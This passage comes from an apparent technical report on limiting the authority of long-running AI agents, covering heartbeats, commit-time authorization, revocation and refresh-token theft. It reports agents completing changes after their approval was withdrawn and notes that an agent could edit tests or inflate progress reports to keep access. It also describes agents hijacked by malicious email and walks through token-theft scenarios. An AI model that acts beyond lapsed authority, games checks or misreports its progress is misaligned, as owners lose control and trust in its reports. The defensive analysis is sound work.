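| 5 minutes | 3 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

With 60-minute tokens, almost all of the delay comes from the token's lifetime. Sending heartbeats every ten seconds instead of every minute would cut the longest delay only from 63 minutes to 60.5, so a company that adds heartbeats should shorten its tokens first.

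Short signal intervals and low limits on missed signals make false alarms more likely. Suppose the controller sends a signal every minute, the server refuses renewals after three missed signals, and a restart silences the controller for ten minutes. The server then refuses renewals for about seven minutes. An agent with five-minute tokens will need a renewal in that time, but an agent with hourly tokens has only about a 12% chance of needing one. The agent can recover without its owner if the server resumes renewals when the signals return. If the server revokes the refresh token instead, a restart at 2 a.m. stops the work until the owner arrives.

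The delay can also add up through a chain of agents. Suppose each agent sends the signals for its sub-agents and continues until its own token expires. If the controller fails, the main agent may last *kh* + *a*, and its sub-agents another *kh* + *a* after that. With the settings in the table's second row, the main agent could continue for 8 minutes, its sub-agents for 16, and their sub-agents for 24. If every level instead depends directly on the controller's signal, the limit stays at 8 minutes for all of them.

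A heartbeat works best against abandoned agents and stolen refresh tokens. If the company shuts down the controller, a thief with a copy of the refresh token can't keep renewing without also forging the heartbeat. But while the controller is running, the server also renews the thief's credentials. The heartbeat therefore needs its own key, which the agent's software can't read.

### What a progress report proves

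A heartbeat shows that something is running. The server can also require the agent to report its progress, such as 148 of 400 invoices matched, and renew the credential only if the figure has risen since the last report. The main weakness of this check is that the agent writes the report, so a higher figure still shows only that the agent is running and can produce a larger number.

The objection holds in each case where the owner would most want renewal to stop. An agent that has followed instructions in a malicious email can report steady progress while it copies the mailbox. A stuck agent may believe it is making progress. On Tuesday afternoon, after the auditors have taken over the accounts, the invoice agent can truthfully report that it matched another 30 invoices, even though nobody wants the work any more.

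An agent's progress report is a safer reason to stop renewing its credential than to keep renewing it. If the server acts on a false report that the job is finished, the worst result is usually that someone has to restart an unfinished job, but acting on a false report that the work is going well could let a hijacked agent keep its access.

Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO is stricter. It ignores the model's claim that a subgoal is complete, both when extending a permission and when closing one. One reason to ignore the claim when closing is that a malicious file could persuade the model to say it had finished, which would halt legitimate work. For the invoice agent, the risk of a false stop seems worth taking, because the owner can restart the job in a minute, whereas the agent might otherwise hold unused access for two days. In Hardt's procedure, the agent's claim prompts a question to the user,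 which avoids false stops but requires someone to be there to answer.

### Events that somebody else records

A server can rely more on events that the agent doesn't report itself. Santos-Grueiro trusts the results of tests that PORTICO runs, phase changes that the surrounding workflow software records, and approvals or revocations from a signed-in person. An authorization server could use similar events if it were connected to the systems that record them.

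| Event | Who records it | How the agent might influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | The program that runs the tests | By editing the tests |
| Ticket closed | The ticket system | By closing or reopening the ticket, if it has permission |
| Limit on token renewals reached | The authorization server | By making needless renewals, which only shortens its own access |
| Spending limit reached | The payment service or another system that meters spending | By spending through a route that the system doesn't meter |
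| Accounting period locked | The accounting system | Not at all, if only staff can lock it |
| Owner's account disabled | The company's directory | Not at all, if it has no administrator rights |

An event is independent only if the agent can't cause it. In Santos-Grueiro's contract for the timeout task, the agent may edit `tests/test_api.py`, the focused test for the file it starts with. An agent that can edit a test can weaken it until it passes, or break it to keep a temporary permission open. Making the test read-only would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't update it for the new timeout setting. A second set of tests that the agent can't change would solve both problems, but someone would have to write them.

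The invoice agent has the same difficulty. The accounting service could count the unmatched invoices, and the authorization server could end the mission when the count reached zero. But the agent posts the corrections, so it could bring the count to zero by posting false ones. And if one supplier never replies, the count will stay at one, so the mission still needs the Friday ceiling to end it.

A spending limit tracks how much an agent has used. This helps limit damage but has little to do with progress, since an agent can spend its whole budget on one dispute. The July draft on missions doesn't define limits on money, calls or working time, because McGuinness includes only limits that a named party can enforce. An authorization server can count the tokens it issues but can't monitor what the agent does with them. McGuinness leaves spending limits, and the software that would measure spending,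 to an experimental companion document.

Most of these events are good reasons to end an agent's access, but their absence is a poor reason to renew it. If staff lock the third-quarter accounts, no further corrections are possible, and the agent's permission to post them should end. If the accounts are still open, the manager may want the work to continue, or she may have forgotten about it. Similarly, a passing test can show that a subgoal is complete, but a failing test doesn't show that the agent should have more time.

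A company could use this with McGuinness's design today if its authorization server supported missions. A small program could watch the accounting system and revoke the mission when someone locks the quarter. The program would need an administrator's right to revoke missions, but no access to mail, contracts or the contents of the accounts. McGuinness requires a way to revoke a mission but doesn't define the format of the request, so each company would have to build the connection for its own server.

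If a member of staff locked the quarter on Tuesday afternoon because of the auditors' decision, the program would stop the agent within one token lifetime. The program could not detect the decision if it existed only in an email to the manager.

### What the proposals leave to judgment

Someone still has to decide whether an action serves the task. McGuinness leaves that question out of the July draft and assigns the checking of individual actions to a separate layer. Translating a goal into permissions also requires judgment. Two authorization servers may derive different permissions from the same goal, and a server that uses a language model may get different results from one run to the next. McGuinness therefore prefers to have the agent's software propose exact permissions and the server only narrow them. The manager still has to notice if the permissions on her screen go beyond her goal.

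Santos-Grueiro's approach relies on the judgment of whoever writes the contract before the work begins. PORTICO enforces the contract even if it is mistaken. Eight templates reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on held-out tasks, which suggests that people could reuse much of the work. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or how often two people would write the same one. Coding tasks also have tests and files that make good boundaries, but the invoice agent's owner would have to decide when a supplier dispute counts as settled, and suppliers' emails are often vague about that.

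Hardt's person server can judge each request with the mission and its history available. It directly records which services the agent asked to use and when, but it relies on the agent for the reasons behind those requests and for reports of what the agent did with its access. A hijacked agent that asks for the same mail access every hour, with the same plausible reason, would look exactly like the agent that the manager approved on Monday morning to the server.

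## Checking authority when an action takes effect

Hardt's person server decides on the invoice agent's access once an hour, so the agent may post several corrections before the next decision. Most of the other designs also let an agent keep acting between renewals. Suppose the agent works through 400 invoices at an even pace, and the auditors take over just after a renewal. With an hourly token, the agent could process up to six more invoices. With five-minute tokens, it could process one more, but it would need 2,589 renewals instead of 213.

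The fifth answer starts from the view that no token lifetime is right for a long task, because any lifetime is a guess about how soon the owner or the facts might change. If the accounting service checks the agent's authority as it saves each correction, nobody has to guess, and the token only identifies the agent. An agent whose approval ended at 2:15 can't post at 2:16, even if its token works until 3:00.

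### What the service checks

Santos-Grueiro, who also built PORTICO, calls this *commit-time authorization* in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). The commit point is the last moment when the system can withhold an action, such as just before the accounting service saves a correction. At that point, one complete justification must cover the exact action. The justification can have five parts, shown here for a $12,400 correction that the finance manager approved on Tuesday.

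| Part | What must be true | For the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval for this exact action is in force | The manager hasn't withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The invoice record is still at version 7, which she saw |
| Dependencies | Any work the action was waiting for is complete | The sub-agent checking the supplier's statement has finished |
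| Binding | The request matches what the owner approved | The invoice, the operation and the amount are the same |
| Eligibility | The request may still come by this route | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that sent it |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The service's owner decides which of the other three matter for each kind of action.

The approval service signs the claim about the approval, and the accounting service signs the claim about the version. The agent carries only reference numbers and can't vouch for any of these facts. A malicious email might persuade the model that the manager had agreed, but the accounting service would still find no signed approval.

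### Why facts from two approvals don't add up to one

Suppose the manager approves the correction when the invoice record is at version 7. The supplier then sends a credit note, and the record moves to version 8. The finance director approves the correction for version 8 but withdraws that approval an hour later. The manager's approval is still in force.

A careless check would test separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval refers to the current version. The manager's approval would pass the first test and the director's would pass the second, even though nobody's current approval covers the correction at version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling*.

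A single justification must supply every required part. A careless check requires only that each part come from some justification, so it accepts parts from different ones. To enforce the correct rule, each signed claim names the justification it belongs to, and the service refuses any set of claims that name different justifications.

If the director's approval for version 8 were still in force, it would be enough for the correction to go ahead. Santos-Grueiro checked these rules with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that the issuing systems are honest and that every protected action passes through the check. Evidence pooling appeared only in cases constructed for the study, so how often it happens in real products is unknown.

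### Checking and writing in one step

A check just before the write isn't quite enough, because the owner can withdraw the approval in between. If one database holds both the approval and the invoice record, the service can check and write in a single transaction. The invoice agent's approvals are likely to be in a different system from the accounts, so Santos-Grueiro adds a *reservation*, a single-use permission that expires quickly:

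1. The agent proposes the correction and names the approvals it relies on.
2. CommitGate, the program that runs the check, gets the signed claims and looks for one complete justification. If there is none, it refuses.
3. The approval service checks that justification again and issues a reservation for this exact correction at this version of the record.
4. The accounting service uses up the reservation in the same transaction that saves the correction. If the record has changed or the reservation has expired, it saves nothing.

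Using a reservation reintroduces a lifetime, though a much shorter one. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each server's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the accounting service can accept the correction up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the approval service issues the reservation, even if someone withdraws the approval in the meantime. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds.

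The usual trade-off over lifetimes also applies to reservations. In a test on a desktop computer with 16 workers sharing one client program, almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired before use. With one-second reservations, more than 98% of the writes succeeded when the workers were changing different records.

### Approvals that didn't cover the action

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about agent products acting outside an approval. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code. All the flaws have since been fixed.

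In 12 of them, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval didn't cover what the product did. A Claude Code user could approve a plugin at a particular version but get the newest code from a branch with the same name. OpenClaw could show a command for approval and leave out some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after something changed. OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it, or run a queued action after its owner had tightened the rules.

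These advisories support checking what an approval covers more strongly than checking whether it is still in force. Shorter-lived tokens would have prevented none of the 12, and none of the 17 involves a person simply withdrawing an approval. The advisories also don't show how often such faults occur, since they include only faults that somebody found and a vendor published.

### What agents do when an approval ends

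Santos-Grueiro tested how five models handle withdrawn approvals by giving them 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a test service. The instructions allowed the change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the agent got no signal, in some it got a factual notice, and in some it had a tool for looking up the current status.

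The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make. Anthropic's service declined to answer some of Claude Fable 5's requests, so that model's figures cover only the answered runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
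| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The three strongest models went ahead in only one of 95 runs when they received a notice. A status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. Notices could come too late, as in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, where the model had sent the final change together with the preparatory step.

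The "no signal" figures make the models look more careless than they were, because in many of those runs the agent had no way to learn of the change. But the agents could have seen 14 of the 36 changes through the tools they used to read data. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

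A second experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to fix two old bugs in the Requests library and publish the result. After the agent had read the approval to publish to production, the test withdrew it without notifying the agent. The unprotected publishing service checked only that the code it was replacing hadn't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made four attempts each. All 12 versions passed their software tests and went into production without approval.

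With protected publishing, which also checked the approval, none of the 12 releases that had lost approval reached production. In 11 cases the agent published to staging instead, and in one it stopped. The instructions had named staging as the fallback, and staging had its own approval, so this doesn't show that the agents were good at finding alternatives by themselves. The service also let through all 12 production releases that still had approval, so the check didn't block legitimate work.

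### Approvals that wait overnight

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it didn't recheck the facts after the pause. In 23 runs, 28 changes were waiting for approval when the facts changed, and LangChain made all 28 anyway. With the commit-time check added, it made none of them.

The invoice agent might ask at 2 a.m. to post a $12,400 correction, receive a credit note from the supplier at 6 a.m., and get the manager's approval for the old amount at 9 a.m. The commit-time check would then refuse the correction because the record had a new version.

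Batching changes can cause a related problem. All five models put two changes to the same record into one request, and both approvals referred to version 7. The first change moved the record to version 8, so the protected service refused the second. If two of the manager's eight overnight corrections affect the same record, she may have to approve one of them twice. A policy that tracks individual fields instead of the whole record would avoid some of these refusals, but someone would have to decide which fields matter.

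### The added delay

Santos-Grueiro compared CommitGate with a simpler program that made the same checks. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check when requests ran one at a time, and less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures don't show how much time the checks would add to a service that has none, but the whole process is fast enough for the invoice agent. Even if the agent posted a correction for each of its 400 invoices, the process would take about 23 seconds in total over 72 hours.

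Sub-agents that change the same record at the same time would lose far more time. When 16 workers tried this, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first change made their approvals out of date.

### What the check leaves out

Commit-time authorization covers changes but not reading. A thief with the invoice agent's mail token can do harm just by reading messages. Unless the mail service checks current authority each time it releases a message, the thief can keep reading until the token expires.

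The check also can't show that a permitted correction is a good one. A standing rule can authorize every correction up to $500, so a hijacked agent could post many false corrections of $499. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that a service can determine definitively whether an action follows the rules, but can only estimate whether the user wanted it.

### A queued message that still acts

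The commit-time check decides on one action at a time, but an owner who ends a job wants to know that nothing more will happen anywhere. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), Zhu and Wang give an example in which all the usual signs of a stopped agent are present and it still acts:

1. The agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider.
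2. The program controlling the agent requests cancellation and gets a reply that it succeeded.
3. It revokes the agent's token.
4. It sees that the agent's process has exited.
5. A worker on another machine picks up the message and completes the reservation.

The queue accepted the message while the agent still had authority, and nothing in steps 2 to 4 removed it.

The same could happen if the accounting service collected corrections during the day and posted them at midnight. The agent submits one at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, the manager revokes its access at 4:10, and the correction appears in the accounts almost eight hours later, whatever the token's lifetime.

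Shutting down the worker would stop the message, but the worker may also be serving another agent with a valid approval of its own. Zhu and Wang therefore aim for *quiescence* of one approval, a state in which it can't cause any new action at the listed services, while work under other approvals continues. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A central record retires the approval, so nobody can issue or delegate new access under it. The record also fixes the list of services involved and messages in transit.
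2. Each service sets up a *fence*, a rule that refuses any later action relying on the retired approval.
3. Each service signs a report of what it accepted before its fence went up and what is still open.
4. A program matches every message in transit to one recorded outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
5. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A missing report gives "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn that into "quiescent".

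Step 4 is necessary because two services can both report truthfully that they have nothing outstanding while a message is traveling between them.

In the midnight example, a fence would stop the correction if the accounting service checked authority again when it posted the batch. If the service made its final decision at 4 p.m., the correction would still go through, because quiescence doesn't undo anything that was accepted before the fence. The report would list the correction, though, and the manager could have it reversed.

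### The 17 test cases

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases, and all came out as predicted. Five of the cases compare ways of stopping an action that is already on its way. The late action went through in the two cases that used only a cancellation request and in the one that retired the approval without setting up a fence. The fence blocked it in the other two. The fence also worked in two further cases, one after a restart and one where an older process was still running.

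A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

The suite shows that the fence, not the cancellation request, stops the late action. It provides little evidence about real services, because the tests ran locally, the "actions" were harmless entries in a file, and the parts named after real protocols were stand-ins. The general guarantee rests on Zhu and Wang's proofs, which assume that the list of services is complete and that no action can bypass a fence. If an owner forgot that the agent could also send text messages, a "quiescent" result wouldn't cover those messages.

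### Cancellation is a request

MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent, an open protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other) both let one program ask another to cancel a task. Zhu and Wang point out that cancellation is cooperative in both, meaning the receiving program tries to stop, but its reply doesn't prove that the underlying work has ended. *Airlock* (2026) quotes the A2A rule that cancellation is attempted, "but success is not guaranteed". The version of A2A it describes has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one.

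Stopping an agent through its own software can fail in similar ways. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that some tools completed their actions after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

A revocation can also be received but not enforced. Some services accept push signals that cancel tokens early, a method called continuous access evaluation. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent such a signal to two receivers, each of which passed it on to four gateways that controlled agents' access to tools. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in the test. That proportion depends on how the experiment divided the calls, so it isn't an estimate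 of how often this happens.

A settings page that shows "access revoked" for the invoice agent may mean only that one server has recorded the decision. The manager should check the accounting service's own log for refused requests before she tells the auditors that the agent has stopped.

### Resuming without repeating

An agent that may lose its authority at any moment needs *checkpoints*, saved records of its progress. The invoice agent should save one before each correction, recording what it is about to post, and another when the accounting service confirms the correction. If the agent stops and later resumes, each correction is in one of three states: never sent, sent and confirmed, or sent with no reply.

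The third state causes trouble because, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains, an error from a remote service doesn't prove that nothing happened. The service may have saved the correction and then lost the connection. Some agent frameworks resume by running earlier steps again, which could post the correction twice.

An *idempotency key* prevents a retry from posting the same correction twice. The agent attaches a unique identifier to each correction, and the service stores it in the same transaction as the change. If the identifier arrives again, the service doesn't repeat the change. The identifier should stay the same when the agent gets a new access token, or the service would treat a retry after the renewal as a new request. The agent can't provide this protection by keeping its own list, because only the service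 has a record of what it saved.

Even with a key, an agent that loses its authority may not learn the outcome of a request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's permission blocks the retry but doesn't show whether the first request went through. The agent's permission to look up the status of its own corrections should therefore last longer than its permission to post them. A day of read-only access to those records would be enough for the agent to give the manager an accurate list.

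### Stopping, finishing or undoing

Some changes take more than one step. Suppose the agent corrects an invoice by reversing the wrong entry and then posting the right one. If its authority ends between the two steps, stopping leaves the accounts with no entry for that invoice.

Bhatia and Neuman describe a costlier case. A user's agent pays a deposit to hold an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security program correctly halts the process, and the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that designers count this as a success because they evaluate the decision to stop without considering the user's loss.

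The usual remedy comes from databases. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a *saga* splits a long operation into small transactions and pairs each one with another that undoes it. The undoing step needs permission too, and the agent has just lost its permission. The proposals differ on how to provide it:

- Bhatia and Neuman would include the undo action in the original credential.
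- *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has the rule that permits an action also permit its reversal if the conditions later fail.
- *Agent libOS* (2026) treats every reversal as a separate action that needs its own authorization.

Separate authorization is safer against theft, because no permission survives the revocation. Granting the undo permission in advance is better for the invoice agent at 3 a.m., when nobody is there to authorize it. The risk is small if the permission is narrow. For example, it could allow the agent to reverse each entry it posted, once, for up to 24 hours after its other access ends, provided nobody has changed the entry since. A thief could use this permission to remove valid corrections, but staff could find them in the log and post them again.

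Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy, reliable recovery might make developers less careful about the checks that come before it. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data.

The right choice also depends on why the authority ended:

| Situation | Sensible default for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Someone may have stolen the credential | Stop at once, and let staff repair any half-made change |
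| The auditors have taken over, and the agent has reversed an entry without replacing it | Undo the reversal, so the auditors find the accounts as they were |
| The manager's account is disabled, and the agent has posted a correction but not told the supplier | Leave the correction, send nothing, and list it for her successor |
| A posting got no reply | Look up its status and don't send it again |

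The owner has to set these defaults before the job starts, and the service that ends the agent's authority has to record why. If only one small step remains, the agent could instead finish the change, but the owner should approve that specific exception in advance.

Ordering the steps well avoids some of these choices. If the accounting service accepts the reversal and the new entry as a single transaction, the agent can't stop between them. Steps that can't be undone, such as emailing a supplier, should come last. Few researchers have tested recovery in these conditions. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offered any way to roll back an agent's actions. None measured rollback of outside actions after the agent's authority had lapsed.

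### Every service has to take part

The code for commit-time checks is short. Santos-Grueiro's shared evaluator has 227 lines, and each of the three test services needed about 100 more. Persuading the provider to install it is harder. The manager's company can't change how an outside accounting service saves an entry, and an outside mail provider has little reason to check the company's approval system before sending each message.

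Without the provider's help, the company can put its own program between the agent and the service to check the approval just before forwarding each request. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, such a check caught approvals that had already ended but missed those withdrawn between the check and the write. That gap might be a second or less, compared with up to an hour for a token. The company's program would give most of the benefit for corrections that the service posts immediately, but none for those that wait in a queue until midnight. It also works only if the agent has no other route to the service.

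Checking every action makes the agent depend on the approval service all the time. If that service fails at 3 a.m., an agent with an hourly token can keep working until the token expires, but an agent with commit-time checks can't post anything until the service recovers. Santos-Grueiro didn't test this kind of outage.

Quiescence needs even more cooperation from services, since each must be able to set up a fence and report what it has already accepted. The manager's mail, accounts and contracts are with three separate providers. If the mail provider can do neither, the result for the whole job is "indeterminate", even if the other two have stopped everything.

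## Does a short token limit harm if it renews itself?

Until mail and accounting providers install checks of that kind, most long-running agents will depend on short-lived access tokens that their software renews automatically. People who work on these systems disagree about how much protection this gives. Some argue that a refresh token is effectively a long-lived credential, because whoever holds it can keep getting access tokens for as long as it lasts. Others argue that it is still a real improvement on a permanent key.

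### The disguise argument and the reply

One argument is that a short token limit disguises long-lived access. If the invoice agent's refresh token for the accounting service lasts 90 days, anyone who can use it has 90 days of access, whether each access token lasts an hour or a minute. Vendors' advice supports this. Auth0 tells developers to store refresh tokens securely because they "essentially allow a user to remain authenticated forever", and in *Refresh tokens*, WSO2 tells users of its sign-in server to protect them as carefully as passwords. The IETF calls refresh tokens an attractive target because they carry all the access the user granted, while an access token may carry only part of it.

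Ping Identity, however, considers refresh tokens safer than long-lived access tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. The agent sends its access token to a service with every request but its refresh token only to the authorization server, so a leak from the accounting service's logs would reveal only access tokens. If the invoice agent makes ten requests for each of its 400 invoices, it sends access tokens 4,000 times and refresh tokens 213 times.

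An authorization server can also tie a refresh token to one client, so a thief who copies the token still needs the client's secret. Coding agents left running on laptops are public clients, which have no secret, so they lack this protection unless the server binds the token to a key.

A server can refuse a refresh token at each use, as supporters point out, but this is a limited advantage because a service can refuse a permanent key too. If the service looks up the key on every request, it can cut off the holder at once, whereas a signed access token may keep working for the rest of its hour. The refresh token does better when the provider limits how long it can be renewed, because access then ends even if nobody cancels it.

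How much a short-lived access token helps depends on what went wrong. In the cases below, the finance manager consents at 9 a.m. Monday, access tokens for the accounting service last 60 minutes, and the 72-hour job ends at 9 a.m. Thursday. The refresh token and any replacement for it stop working 90 days (2,160 hours) after she consents. In cases of theft from the running agent, the thief copies the token at 7 p.m. Monday, ten hours into the job and just after the agent renewed its access.

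### A stolen access token

If a thief finds an agent's access token in a log file at 7 p.m. and the token expires at 8 p.m., the thief can use it for one hour. A single 72-hour token with 62 hours left would have worked for 61 hours longer. The short expiry prevents that extra access even if nobody notices the theft. The argument that a self-renewing short token is just a long-lived token in disguise doesn't account for this difference.

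Before a one-hour token expires, a script that reads ten entries a second could copy 36,000 accounting entries, which may be all of them. Expiry therefore protects entries added later much better than entries already in the accounts.

The one-hour limit also holds only if the thief copied the token just once. An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can copy each new access token as it arrives. According to a SecAppDev training handout on browser applications, that attack lasts as long as the user is online or the application is open. A person closes the browser in the evening, but the invoice agent runs all night, so the intruder would have access for the remaining 62 hours.

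### A stolen refresh token without rotation

Suppose the thief copies the refresh token, the agent is a public client, and the server keeps the same refresh token after each renewal. The thief can exchange the refresh token for a new access token every hour until the ceiling, 2,150 hours later. An access token issued just before the ceiling may add one more hour. The thief's access continues for about 87 days after the job ends on Thursday.

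The agent keeps working normally because its copy of the token is as valid as the thief's. The authorization server receives two renewals an hour instead of one, and it might detect the change if it checked for that pattern.

An idle limit ends a refresh token that nobody uses, but the thief's renewals count as use. If the provider sets an idle limit but no maximum lifetime, the thief could keep access indefinitely. Changing the manager's password might not end that access either. The IETF allows servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but doesn't require it, so she would have to check whether her provider does.

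### A stolen refresh token with rotation and reuse detection

With rotation, each renewal replaces the refresh token, and a second use of a replaced token reveals the theft. Against a running agent this works quickly:

1. At 7 p.m. the agent receives a new refresh token, and the thief copies it.
2. At 7:05 the thief exchanges the copy for an access token and a replacement refresh token. The thief can repeat this with each replacement.
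3. At 8 p.m. the agent presents the token it received at 7 p.m. The server has already replaced that token, so it revokes the active refresh token, which the thief holds.
4. The thief can't renew again. An access token that the thief obtained at 7:59 may work until 8:59.

The thief's access lasts up to two hours instead of 2,150. *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for developers, says the server can also cancel access tokens, in which case the thief's access may end at 8 p.m. But the agent's connection breaks too, and the accounting work stops for 13 hours until the manager signs in on Tuesday morning.

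If a thief waits until after 8 p.m., the agent will already have used the token, so the thief's copy won't work and presenting it will set off the alarm.

Some servers rotate tokens without the alarm. Django OAuth Toolkit, a library for building authorization servers, rotates refresh tokens by default, but developers have to switch on a separate setting to cancel the whole chain when someone reuses an old token. If that setting is off, the agent gets an error at 8 p.m. while the thief's replacement token keeps working. The manager signs in on Tuesday, the agent starts a new chain, and the thief may keep using the old one until it reaches the ceiling. Everyone involved would probably take the error for an ordinary sign-in failure.

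### A finished or paused agent sets off no alarm

Reuse detection depends on the rightful agent renewing again. The invoice agent renews for the last time at 8 a.m. on Thursday and receives a refresh token that it will never use. If someone copies that token from the agent's saved files or a backup after the job ends, the agent will never present the same token and trigger detection. At 9 a.m. on Thursday the ceiling is still 87 days away, so the thief can keep renewing access until then. The server receives one renewal an hour, as it did during the job.

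Philippe De Ryck described this weakness on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in 2020. A thief can keep stealing the newest refresh token and wait to use it until the original client is no longer active. He also described an attack that avoids the chain. Malicious code in the browser asks the authorization server for a fresh set of tokens, which the server grants without a prompt because the user is still signed in. The new tokens are unrelated to the old ones, so no reuse occurs. This attack is much more of a danger for an agent that works inside its owner's browser than for a program on a company server, which has no signed-in browser session to exploit.

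De Ryck concluded that refresh token rotation adds little security in browsers, but he assumed malicious code was already running in the application, which is a severe compromise. Rotation protects better against a single leaked copy of a refresh token, as the two-hour case shows, provided the agent is still running.

A paused agent leaves a shorter gap in detection. If the invoice agent stops at 8 p.m. to wait for the manager's approval and its software stops renewing the token, a theft cannot be detected for 13 hours. An agent that wakes once a day leaves a gap of up to 24 hours. An agent that wakes once a quarter would next renew after 91 or 92 days, which is past the ceiling, so it would never detect the theft.

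The software can close the gap during a pause by continuing to renew every hour, because each renewal tests whether someone else has used the refresh token. When the job is finished, it is better to revoke the refresh token, as some of the task-based designs do. Deleting the saved token from the agent's machine isn't enough, because a copy elsewhere still works.

### An agent that goes wrong and renews legitimately

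In the last case, the agent itself causes the harm and no credential is stolen. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, 17 hours into the job, it starts posting false corrections, either because it misread a supplier's email or because the email contained malicious instructions. An hour later, the server renews the agent's access token because the request comes from the right software, with a valid refresh token, for permissions that the manager granted.

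The agent successfully renews its token at the accounting service 54 more times before Thursday morning. At an even pace, it processes about 306 of its 400 invoices in those 55 hours. With five-minute tokens, it would make 659 renewals and process the same number of invoices. Expiry alone doesn't stop the agent, because it can always get the next token. If a hijacked agent kept running after the job was done, the 90-day ceiling might be the first thing to stop it.

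Short tokens start to matter when someone intervenes. Suppose the manager notices the false corrections at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and immediately cancels the agent's access. By then, the agent has been wrong for seven hours and has processed about 39 invoices. As calculated earlier, it can still process up to six more with hourly tokens, or one with five-minute tokens.

The total time is therefore the time it takes someone to notice and cancel, plus the time left on the current token. When noticing takes seven hours, moving from 60-minute to five-minute tokens cuts the longest total by about 11%. If monitoring software detected trouble within ten minutes, the same change would cut the longest total from 70 minutes to 15, or by 79%. A company that has nobody watching overnight gains little from shorter tokens until it can detect trouble faster.

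### What shorter tokens change

The table compares the longest possible misuse under both token lifetimes. The thefts from the running agent happen at 7 p.m. on Monday.

| Case | 60-minute access tokens | 5-minute access tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Access token copied once | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Refresh token copied, no rotation | 2,151 hours | 2,150 hours 5 minutes |
| Refresh token copied from the running agent, reuse detection on | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
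| Refresh token copied as the job ends, reuse detection on | 2,089 hours | 2,088 hours 5 minutes |
| Agent goes wrong, nobody notices before the job ends | 55 hours | 55 hours |
| Agent goes wrong, manager cancels at 9 a.m. on Tuesday | 8 hours | 7 hours 5 minutes |

In the two cases where a thief's access lasts for months, a lower ceiling limits that access far more than a shorter access token lifetime does. With the Friday 5 p.m. ceiling described earlier, 104 hours after consent, a thief who took an unrotated refresh token on Monday evening could renew for 94 hours instead of 2,150. A thief who copied the token as the job ended would have 32 hours instead of 2,088. The lower ceiling works even if nobody detects the theft, but either the provider must let the customer choose it or the agent's software must revoke the token at that time.

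The disguise argument therefore holds for agents that go wrong and for stolen refresh tokens whose rightful user has stopped renewing. It fails for leaked access tokens, and mostly fails for refresh tokens stolen from a running agent if the provider has working reuse detection. The weight each case deserves depends on how often it happens, and there is little evidence on that.

### The Drift theft

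In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool from the sales-software company Salesloft, to take data from companies that had connected it to their Salesforce customer records. According to the Google investigators' account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker exported large volumes of data from August 8 until at least August 18 and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On August 9 the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens and that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The campaign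 lasted at least ten days, far longer than a one-hour access token would. That fits the argument that a short token that renews itself works like a long-lived one, but doesn't prove it, because Larsen and colleagues don't give the tokens' lifetimes or specify whether the attacker renewed them.

### Credentials that outlive their purpose

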